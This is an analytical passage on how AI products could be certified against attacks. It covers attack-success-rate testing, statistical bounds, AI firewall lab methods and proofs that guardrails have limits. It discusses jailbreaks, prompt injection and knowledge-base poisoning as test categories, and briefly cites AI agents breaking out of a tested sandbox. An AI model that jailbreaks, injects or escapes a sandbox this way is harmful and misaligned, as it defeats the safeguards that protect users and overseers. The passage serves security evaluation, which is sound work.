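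The tests mostly cover ordinary harmful requests. The rules for the question banks specify topics, languages and media such as text and images, but they don't require jailbreaks, repeated attempts or an attacker who adapts. A provider could choose to include jailbreaks. For injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, the standard requires the provider to monitor what users put into the model. Assessors check this by reviewing documents and logs, and the standard sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

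The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reflects this emphasis. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the official English title uses "security", but the translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. A 90% score is useful evidence of how a model answers people who simply ask for prohibited content, but much weaker evidence of how it answers someone who is willing to spend hours getting around a refusal.

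### Private certificates and laboratory tests

Some private schemes test AI systems against attacks before issuing a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched one for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and data privacy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the security assessment includes adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

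Certification also requires BSI, the British standards and certification company, to audit the applicant's AI governance, policies and operational controls. The startup repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits, which suits AI products better than a certificate that may last five years without a retest.

A buyer can't infer an attack success rate from an AIUC-1 certificate, because certification depends on both the testing and the audit. The buyer should ask which attacks the testers used, how many succeeded, what limit the product had to meet and who paid for the audit. BSI markets its audit to companies that want the certificate, so an auditor has some reason to keep applicants happy, as a Common Criteria laboratory does.

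In 2026, two American laboratories published methods for testing products, often called AI firewalls, that screen the inputs and outputs of AI models. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) covers attacks such as prompt injection, extraction of sensitive data and the planting of malicious documents in a company's knowledge base. It also covers failures that need no attacker, such as invented citations. Eight of its 32 scenarios check that the product doesn't block harmless requests, including messages that merely quote malicious text. A product loses marks for stopping an attack without recording it, because security staff then can't investigate.

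SecureIQLab (2026) announced that it pays for the tests itself and that no vendor influences the method or results. It planned to test up to 20 vendors and publish the results before the Black Hat security conference in August. Vendors may still become customers, since SecureIQLab invited vendors to buy reprints and license its badge for their marketing after a similar test of cloud firewalls. A laboratory that earns money this way benefits when vendors have good results to advertise. Vendors can also read the scenarios in the public test plan and dispute their results before publication.

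NSS Labs (2026) plans a larger test, with hundreds of thousands of attack variations across eight areas. It doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance. It named the test equipment company Keysight Technologies as its lead partner but did not disclose in its announcement who pays. Each product faces tests that match its publicly documented features, which is fair to specialised products but makes totals hard to compare. A vendor that documents fewer features will face fewer tests, much as a Common Criteria applicant can exclude the model from the evaluation.

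Both laboratories intend their results to inform buyers, and neither presents them as a security certificate. NSS Labs doesn't intend to name a single winner, and SecureIQLab describes its results as performance figures rather than ratings. A certifier could adopt either method but would have to decide what score is good enough for a particular use.

### Tuning to a threshold

When a number decides whether a product passes, the developer has a reason to improve the number without improving security. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 400 of the 2,000 questions in a test bank, a failure rate of 20%. The developer could train it to answer 200 of those questions acceptably. The model would then score 90% on the bank and could pass, even if it still failed 20% of new questions.

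Under the Chinese standard, the provider prepares the test questions and could also train its model on them. The standard suggests, as a safety measure, building a bank of risky questions, using it to optimise the model and then testing again. It names this bank separately from the banks that decide the result, but has no rule against using the same questions in both. A provider acting in good faith would keep the questions separate, because otherwise the test can't show whether the training worked on other questions.

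Tuning a product to the test does less harm in biometrics than in language models. FIDO laboratories give vendors the recipes for the fakes well before testing. If a vendor adjusts its sensor to reject a particular material, the sensor also becomes harder for thieves to fool with that material. A language model that has learned to refuse one wording of a request may still comply with another, so similar preparation can improve its security much less.

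The usual defense against tuning is to keep the attacks secret and replace them often. NSS Labs' limits on what vendors see help with secrecy. In a statement carried by CIO Influence, Ahmed Garhy, SecureIQLab's vice-president of engineering, argued that fixed test scripts become outdated before the results are published. China's standard calls for question banks to be updated at least once a month, but this offers little protection against tuning if the provider also writes the new questions.

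Test attacks are hard to keep secret when the vendor hosts the product, because every attack passes through the vendor's servers, where the vendor could record it and train against it before the next round. To deal with a similar problem, FIDO requires that a laboratory have exclusive access to biometric software while testing it in a container, and it forbids the vendor to keep or receive the test images. An AI developer could supply an isolated copy of its product on similar terms, but this would be expensive for a large model, and the copy might lack safeguards that run elsewhere in the developer's systems.

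Vendors also have a legitimate interest in seeing the attacks that succeeded against their systems, because without the details they can't fix the weakness or check whether the judge made a mistake. A laboratory could disclose the successful attacks after the test and retire them, but it would then need a steady supply of new ones that are at least as good.

New attacks can also change how hard the pass mark is to meet, as suggested by Claude Opus 5's measured rate, which rose after Gray Swan updated its benchmark. FIDO's secretariat reviews the fakes to keep them roughly equivalent between laboratories. A certifier of AI products could test several unchanged models on both the old and new attacks and adjust the limit for the difference in success rates. Without that adjustment, whether a developer passes might depend on when it applied.

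## Statistical guarantees from sampled attacks

A product's measured attack success rate can by chance fall below the maximum allowed for certification, because it is based on a limited number of attempts. A statistical bound accounts for this by setting an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the true rate under the conditions sampled.

Bounds suit certification because the certifier can fix the limit, the confidence level and the number of trials before testing starts, and anyone who has the results can check the arithmetic. The tester needs no access to the model's internals, and the same calculation works for a chatbot, an agent or a face scanner. A second laboratory can also repeat the test and contradict the certificate, which is much harder when the certificate states only that the developer followed a sound process.

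### What a clean test can show

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. After 300 attempts with no successes, the bound is about 1%.

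A certifier can solve the formula for the number of attempts a test needs. A test with one successful attack can still meet the limit, but it needs more than 1.5 times as many attempts as a test with none.

| Limit to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

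The true attack success rate can still be above 0% when the measured rate is 0%. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the true rate. Claude Opus 5 had no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which gives a bound of 2.3%. Even 0 successes in 720 attempts would give a bound of 0.42%. All three bounds assume independent trials.

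Testers need many more trials when the attacker can keep trying. To show that an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has less than a 1% chance of getting in, a tester would have to show that a single try has at most about a 0.001% chance of success. That takes nearly 300,000 trials without a successful attack, which is feasible for an automated attack on a chatbot but expensive for an agent that spends an hour on each task.

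The 95% confidence level describes the test's error rate, not how likely a particular product is to be secure. A product with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a successful attack. If its developer can run the test 20 times and submit only the best result, that chance rises to about 64%. A certifier therefore needs to know about every test the developer ran, including the failed ones.

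### Why ten repeats are not ten trials

Testers often run the same attack scenario several times because a model's responses vary. Ten repeats show how reliably the attack works in that scenario, but little about other scenarios. All ten may succeed because one badly worded tool description makes the agent vulnerable, or all ten may fail because the description is sound, in which case the last nine failures provide almost no information beyond the first.

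Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If each scenario has *m* repeats and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the total number of trials is worth only

total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The table applies this approximation to a clean test of 300 trials, made up of 30 scenarios with ten repeats each.

| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent trials | 95% bound |
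|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

If no attack succeeds, the tester can't tell which row applies, because there are no successes to check for clustering. The cautious choice is to count each scenario as one trial and accept the 9.5% bound. This bound is valid however correlated the repeats are, because the first attempts at each scenario already provide 30 independent trials.

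Scenarios can form clusters too, if one person wrote them all or one automated attacker produced the attacks. Gray Swan's coding test has 40 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of all coding work and the attacker had never succeeded, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios would be 7.2%, and more attempts on the same 40 would not lower it.

### RoMA: estimating failures from near misses

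Counting becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, proposed to measure near misses instead. Their method, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, applies to classifiers, which give each possible label a confidence score. For an image that the model labels correctly, it has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image, each with small random changes up to a fixed size.
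2. Run the model on each copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
4. From the mean and spread of the curve, calculate how often a wrong label would score above a chosen threshold.

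In the paper's worked example, the wrong-label scores for 10,000 randomly changed copies of one image averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Levy and Katz calculate that 95.91% of random changes would produce a score below this threshold, so the estimated failure rate is 4.09%.

RoMA can estimate a failure rate even when no copy in the sample failed, but only by assuming that the fitted curve holds beyond the data. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before rescaling. With rescaling, RoMA produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. Levy and Katz treat the normality check as a guarantee that the scores are sound, which seems too strong. A thousand copies contain almost no information about failures that occur once in a billion, so a curve can fit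 the sample well and still give a badly wrong estimate of their rate.

RoMA scores a model's robustness around a single image. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended it to whole categories by running it on 100 images from each and averaging the scores. On a small image classifier, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. They then used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true average, to bound the error in these results. The chance of an error larger than 5 percentage points was below 0.16% for every category.

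This guarantee is weaker than it appears from the scores. With a 5-point margin, a score of 99.91% only supports a failure rate below about 5.1%. Hoeffding's inequality also requires known limits on the values being averaged, but Levy and colleagues estimated those limits from the same sample. If they had used the only certain limits, 0 and 1, the inequality would have allowed up to a 61% chance that the true score was more than 5 points lower than the measured one.

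### A proposed certificate for the EU AI Act

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to use these tools for certification. They point out that the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risk and achieve suitable robustness, but doesn't say what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. Their framework has two stages.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the system's highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations it must handle. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, since both accept some accidents in exchange for other benefits. In the second stage, the developer uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit. After a material update, the developer repeats the test against the same limit.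 Levy and Perl argue that the result could serve as evidence under Article 9 (risk management) and Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) of the Act.

Separating the two stages is a good idea, whatever the merits of RoMA. A decision about how much risk is acceptable is easier to challenge if an authority publishes it before the test than if a developer builds it into the choice of benchmark.

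The second stage has much less support. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic emergency braking system that must fail at most once in a billion operating hours, a limit borrowed from aviation. They divide the permitted risk between glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, according to how often a car meets each, but report no measurements. The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025). When an exact method could finish within 24 hours, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of its answers. The networks were tiny by current standards, and an error of 1% is ten million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

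In the braking example, a tester using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 2.3 quintillion independent samples to get the margin of error down to one in a billion at 99% confidence. Counting failure-free trials would take 4.6 billion. With either method, the tester would still have to convert the failure rate per image into one per hour.

The method also suits language models poorly. When researchers changed random characters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check even after rescaling. The estimates were still close to the exact counts in a test (94.44% against a true 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%), but Levy and Perl accept that they could not support a formal certificate. They suggest using a different kind of variation, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning, for which the scores usually pass. A certificate based on that variation would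 not cover typing errors, so a buyer worried about them would still have no guarantee.

The RoMA certificate therefore holds only if the inputs are representative, the scores are normally distributed and the changes arise at random within the agreed range. The last condition matters most for security. Levy and Perl say that RoMA measures internal failures and does not cover malicious attacks. A RoMA score could be part of the evidence for robustness under Article 15, but it is not evidence that a product resists attackers.

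### PROSAC: testing an attack at its best settings

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), short for Provably Safe Certification, includes an attacker. It tests image classifiers against attacks that make small changes to a picture so that the model mislabels it. The tester first fixes the attack method, the maximum size of the changes and how that size is measured. The attacker can then choose other settings, such as the number of steps, from a finite list.

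For any choice of settings, the *adversarial risk* is the chance that the model labels a random image correctly and the attack then makes it give a wrong label. PROSAC is concerned with the highest such risk across all the settings. It calls a model (α, ζ)-safe if the test has at most a ζ chance of passing a model whose highest risk exceeds α. The procedure is as follows:

1. Assume that the model is unsafe, meaning that at least one choice of settings gives a risk above α.
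2. Attack *n* images that played no part in the model's training and record the share of successes for a given choice of settings.
3. Calculate a p-value, which limits how likely such a low share would be if the true risk were above α.
4. Find the settings that give the highest p-value, and certify the model only if this value is at most ζ.

If no attack succeeds, the p-value is (1 − α)^*n*, as in the zero-failure bound. PROSAC extends that bound to tests with some successes and to an attacker who picks the best settings. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 images, with α at 10% and ζ at 5%. Under their formula, a model would pass if the best settings succeeded on no more than about 80 images, which is below 100 (10% of 1,000) to allow for luck.

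Trying every choice of settings would be slow, so the researchers use a search algorithm that concentrates on the most promising ones. The search might miss the worst case, but they show that a cut-off somewhat stricter than ζ preserves the guarantee. In a check with 100 choices of settings, the search produced a higher p-value than an exhaustive comparison did, which makes refusing a certificate more likely.

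The PROSAC paper tested nine models against four attack methods. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, and vision transformers, a newer design, were safer than older convolutional networks. Training on attacked images also helped, but made the models less accurate on ordinary images. As the permitted changes to the images grew, every model became harder to certify. A PROSAC certificate therefore means little unless it states the size of change it covers.

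The guarantee holds only for the attack method, size limit and list of settings used in the test, and for images like those tested. A new method could succeed far more often without contradicting the certificate. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee for every input within a defined distance, does not depend on the attack method but raises other problems. A 10% risk would also be too high for most security purposes. A certifier could set α at 0.1%, but would then need 2,995 images even if no attack succeeded.

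The same procedure could in principle test a language model against one automated attacker. The tester would need a large random sample of tasks and a defined list of the attacker's settings. Limits on pixel changes would have no obvious equivalent for text, since an attacker can rewrite a malicious email completely.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A developer who finds a successful attack during testing usually tries to fix the weakness, then wants to know how likely it is that another kind of failure remains. Software testers face the same question with *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs.

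Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes meeting a company whose fuzzing tool formed part of a security certification scheme for medical devices. The scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme proposed that certifiers set a limit on *residual risk*, the probability that the next input reveals a vulnerability when none has appeared so far.

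The proposal borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes, is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

If 10,000 test inputs produce 20 program behaviours that each appear only once, the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is 0.2%. Many behaviours seen only once suggest that the sample narrowly missed many others. An undiscovered bug would be a new behaviour, but most new behaviours are harmless. *STADS* (2018), which sets out the full framework, therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound on the residual risk.

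The Good-Turing estimate has its own sampling error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a result by McAllester and Ortiz that bounds this error. For 10,000 observations at 95% confidence, the margin is about 5 percentage points, 25 times the estimate in the example. The true error may be much smaller, but a certifier would need about 26 million observations to guarantee a margin of 0.1 points this way. If the 10,000 inputs were independent and revealed no bugs, the rule of three would give a much tighter upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. Good-Turing is more useful when testing has already found failures and the developer wants to know about the kinds it missed.

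Software creates another difficulty, because one input can trigger many new behaviours at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th run reaches a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper's alternative estimate counts the runs that contain at least one such element, and it rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, its typical error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester relying on Good-Turing would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping.

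These estimates assume that every input comes from the same unchanging source. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that many fuzzers break this assumption by learning from earlier results. The chance of finding a particular bug then rises during testing, so an estimate from the early runs can be too low. The paper develops estimators that correct for this in a known fuzzer, but a human attacker may learn in ways that no tester has modelled.

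Even with a fixed source, the result covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate and the bugs the tester's tools can recognise. Böhme describes the result as the risk from an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, and says a certificate should state such conditions clearly. This conditional risk estimate is close to a threat model in the Common Criteria sense, with a probability added.

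### Deciding when to stop testing an AI agent

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing an AI agent. The developer runs the agent on tasks sampled from expected use and records each new kind of failure. After every task, the developer updates an upper bound on the chance that the next task will reveal another new kind. Testing can stop when the bound falls below a chosen limit.

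Ordinary confidence bounds become unreliable if the tester checks them repeatedly and stops when the result looks favourable, because each check is another chance to get a lucky result. Li and colleagues construct a bound that holds at all points in the sequence simultaneously, with the stated confidence, so the developer can check it as often as they like. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and tighter even than an uncorrected one.

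The method can adjust for known differences between the test tasks and those expected after release. It can also use a cheap AI judge for some of the labels, provided that the developer checks enough of them against the correct labels. These features suit AI testing well, but a certifier would have to read the result carefully because the bound excludes kinds of failure that testing has already found, on the assumption that the developer has fixed them or planned for them. A product could therefore have a very low bound and still be open to a known attack. If the developer fixes a failure by retraining the model, the earlier sessions tested a different system, so testing should probably start again.

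### Forecasting rare behaviour

If a model gives no harmful responses to 1,000 test prompts, a company that expects a billion prompts still has little assurance that it won't give any in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict harmful responses at that larger scale. Like RoMA, their method measures more than success or failure in each test. For every prompt, they estimate the probability of a harmful response, which may be small but is often not zero.

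They then look at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*, a transformed version of *p* follows a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × [−log(−log *p*)] + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the top ten and extend the line to a much larger *n* to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be among, say, 90,000. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods from shorter records.

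The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts underestimated the risk in 72% of cases. In a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

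These forecasts can help a developer decide where to look next, and using them is much better than treating a test with no failures as proof of safety. They are not yet statistical bounds, because they have no stated confidence level and can be off by more than a factor of ten. The largest deployment in the experiments had 500,000 prompts, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives in a day.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. To simulate misuse by attackers who don't adapt, they had another model write all the prompts from the same instruction. They acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model, and they leave the effect of this to later research.

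### What the guarantee covers

Every bound in this section limits the failure rate only for inputs drawn in a certain way, and an attacker doesn't have to draw inputs that way. Suppose a certain odd phrase makes an assistant leak private data, and one in ten million ordinary messages contains it. A test on 10,000 ordinary messages will almost certainly find no leaks, which gives a bound of 0.03% on the leak rate. That bound is correct for ordinary messages, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every message and succeed every time.

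Sampling from attacks rather than ordinary use makes a statistical bound more relevant to security, but the bound still applies only to the kinds of attack the tester chose to sample. With enough new scenarios and attempts, a tester could have calculated a very precise bound on the success rate of Gray Swan's original automated attacker against Claude Opus 5. More trials with that version would not have shown how much more often the stronger one succeeded.

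A certificate based on a bound should state the source of the attacks as well as the limit and the confidence level, because the figures are ambiguous without it. For example, a certificate could state that the attack success rate is below 1% at 95% confidence for single attempts by a specified version of an attacker, on tasks sampled from specified uses. A laboratory can test that claim, and a buyer can compare the specified attacker with the attackers they expect.

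## The argument that testing cannot certify security

Some security researchers and reliability engineers doubt that any amount of testing can justify a security certificate. Most of their arguments predate language models and apply equally to attack success rates and other kinds of testing. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof specifically about AI.

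### No observation shows that a system is secure

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A system that nobody has broken may be sound, or it may have a flaw that attackers haven't found yet. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove that the password is safe or refute the prediction that an attacker will guess it one day.

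*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) restates the asymmetry in formal logic. A claim that a system is safe covers every possible input, so no finite list of passed tests can establish it, whereas one input that causes a breach is enough to show that the system is unsafe. The paper's example is a sandbox that OpenAI had tested before AI agents broke out of it in July 2026.

Herley mainly criticises advice of the form "you must do X to be secure", rather than testing. Refuting such advice would require finding a system that is secure without X, and no observation can identify one. New attacks can therefore add to the list of required measures, but no evidence can remove any. This can lead to absurd demands. Someone who follows the usual advice to have a different strong password for each of 100 accounts must memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi.

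A certificate usually makes the opposite kind of claim, that meeting certain requirements is *sufficient* to withstand certain attackers. Herley accepts that one successful attack can refute such a claim if its conditions are clear. "Resists a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because the maker can always reply that the attacker's motivation was unusual. A Common Criteria claim to resist attacks scoring up to 13 points is much easier to refute. An expiry date also helps, because the asymmetry depends on an open-ended future. When a two-year certificate expires, the owner can check whether anyone has broken the product. However, Herley's analysis assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, which is doubtful for quiet data theft.

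The argument is a stronger objection to rules that make a certificate compulsory. If a regulator requires an attack success rate below 1%, no observation can show that 3% would have been good enough. The regulator could compare breaches among certified and uncertified products, but finding no difference wouldn't prove the requirement unnecessary. Attackers may have found an easier route, or the security measure may matter only when another defence fails. If an attack harms one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any effect. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference.

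### One flaw can undo a defence

Engineers can set a load limit for a bridge without loading an identical one until it collapses, and safes carry ratings for how long they resist attack under given conditions. Software is harder to rate because one bug can defeat a defence completely, however well the programmers built the rest of it.

Adding layers of defence may help less than it seems to. Suppose a product has three filters, each of which independently lets through 1% of attack attempts. An attacker who must beat all three at once, with no hint of which one blocked the attempt, needs about a million tries on average (100 × 100 × 100). An attacker who can practise on each filter separately and combine the results needs about 100 tries per filter, or 300 in all. A tester who sent random attempts at the whole product would measure a success rate of one in a million in both cases.

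*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the underlying problem as a lack of continuity. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, so engineers can test it under a heavier load than they expect it to carry and rely on the margin. Software rarely has a scale of stress like this. A model that withstands an elaborate attack may still fail against one the testers would have considered weak.

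Slides from a NIST workshop on software metrics similarly say that calling one program five times as vulnerable as another is nonsense in most cases. Attack success rates encourage such comparisons, but a stronger attacker reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's coding test.

Brittleness is a good reason not to treat a success rate as a measure of strength. It is a weaker objection to reporting the effort required by the easiest attack testers have found, as the Common Criteria do, so long as nobody assumes that no easier attack exists. *Measuring Security*, by Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans, accepts that every security metric depends on assumptions and simplifications. It proposes a common way to group defences by the policies they can enforce and the classes of attack they can stop. A buyer could use such a grouping even if nobody can put a single number on a product's strength.

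### The limits of reliability testing

Reliability engineers reached a similar conclusion without considering attackers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) looked at software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a program would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, which means about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

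Littlewood and Strigini calculate what a clean record is worth. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. The observer can expect a 50% chance of another billion hours without failure only after seeing the program run for a billion hours without failing.

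Fixing bugs during testing doesn't close the gap, because the most troublesome bugs tend to appear first and each later repair improves the program less. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 units after 130. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units over the same period, so nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement.

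Running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote does not avoid this problem, because showing by experiment that the versions fail independently enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. The chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about 1% if they don't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. A certifier should be equally wary of multiplying the failure rates of a model and its filters.

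The figures for aircraft software don't apply directly to chatbots. A tester can show that a failure rate is below 0.1% with about 3,000 trials without a failure, and attacks on a chatbot are quick to run. Butler and Finelli allow for systems that can be tested quickly. They calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would need only 16 days to reach the one-in-a-billion level. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a numerical limit for all systems. They point out that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up and the method for deciding which outputs count as failures then matter more.

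### Why an attacker is worse than chance

Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can seem reliable to one user and unreliable to another, and that nobody knows how to convert results from one environment to another. A reliability test, like a statistical bound, therefore covers only inputs similar to those sampled, and an attacker can choose others.

Rare faults matter much more when an attacker can choose the inputs. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A reliability engineer can reasonably leave such faults alone, especially since a repair might introduce a worse one. But once an attacker knows what triggers a rare fault, it is as useful to them as a frequent one.

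Attackers can also make failures happen at the same time. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours implies roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Accidents that rare would probably happen one at a time, so the airline would have a chance to ground the other aircraft. An attacker who finds a flaw in an AI assistant can use it on every customer's copy within hours.

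Unlike random failures, attackers also respond to repairs by looking for another route when one is closed, and they can wait until a system is certified before acting. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a certificate based on behaviour during assessment does not bound the harm from an attacker who acts only afterwards.

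### The proof announced by NIST

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev considers a company with a policy that forbids some prompts and allows the rest. A *checker* is a program that examines a statement together with a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The main theorem is that for any checker *C*, there is a true statement *T* about the forbidden prompts such that

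*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every proof *p*

The theorem assumes that the AI system works by computation, accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It also needs an infinite number of forbidden prompts, which Vassilev obtains by adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt to make a longer one. The model's design makes no difference. The proof follows a 1974 version of Gödel's argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

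1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of this statement.
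3. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that no short program can produce. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement, even for the prompts of which it is true.

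Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The theorem shows that the checker can't prove a certain fact about the length of the programs that produce a prompt, which is separate from whether the policy forbids that prompt. For example, a simple word filter perfectly enforces a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", even though the theorem still holds. Blocking every prompt would also prevent jailbreaks, but it would make the system useless.

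Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be enough, but there are too many prompts for anyone to check. The second proof is also weak if short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, because the statement in step 1 is then false, and a checker isn't defective for failing to prove a false statement.

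Two papers from November 2026 describe the limit more precisely. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that a guard can block exactly the forbidden outputs of a model only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output is allowed. The word filter meets this condition, but in general a rule against writing programs that would do something harmful when run does not. For an undecidable policy, any guard that stops every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for guardrails between an AI agent and a computer. No algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, and no finite blacklist can stop all the dangerous ones.

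A developer could therefore stop every forbidden output by accepting some unnecessary refusals. The theorems don't establish how many of these refusals users would notice, since an infinite set of blocked outputs might contain almost nothing that anyone wants.

These results don't provide an attack success rate for a particular product, an estimate of the effort an attack needs, or a method of finding either. They apply equally to a chatbot that a beginner can jailbreak in ten minutes and to one that has withstood experts for a year, so a certifier can't use them to pass one and fail the other. They are good reason to reject a maker's claim that a useful, general-purpose assistant resists every possible prompt, but neither the Common Criteria nor the biometric schemes certify anything so broad.

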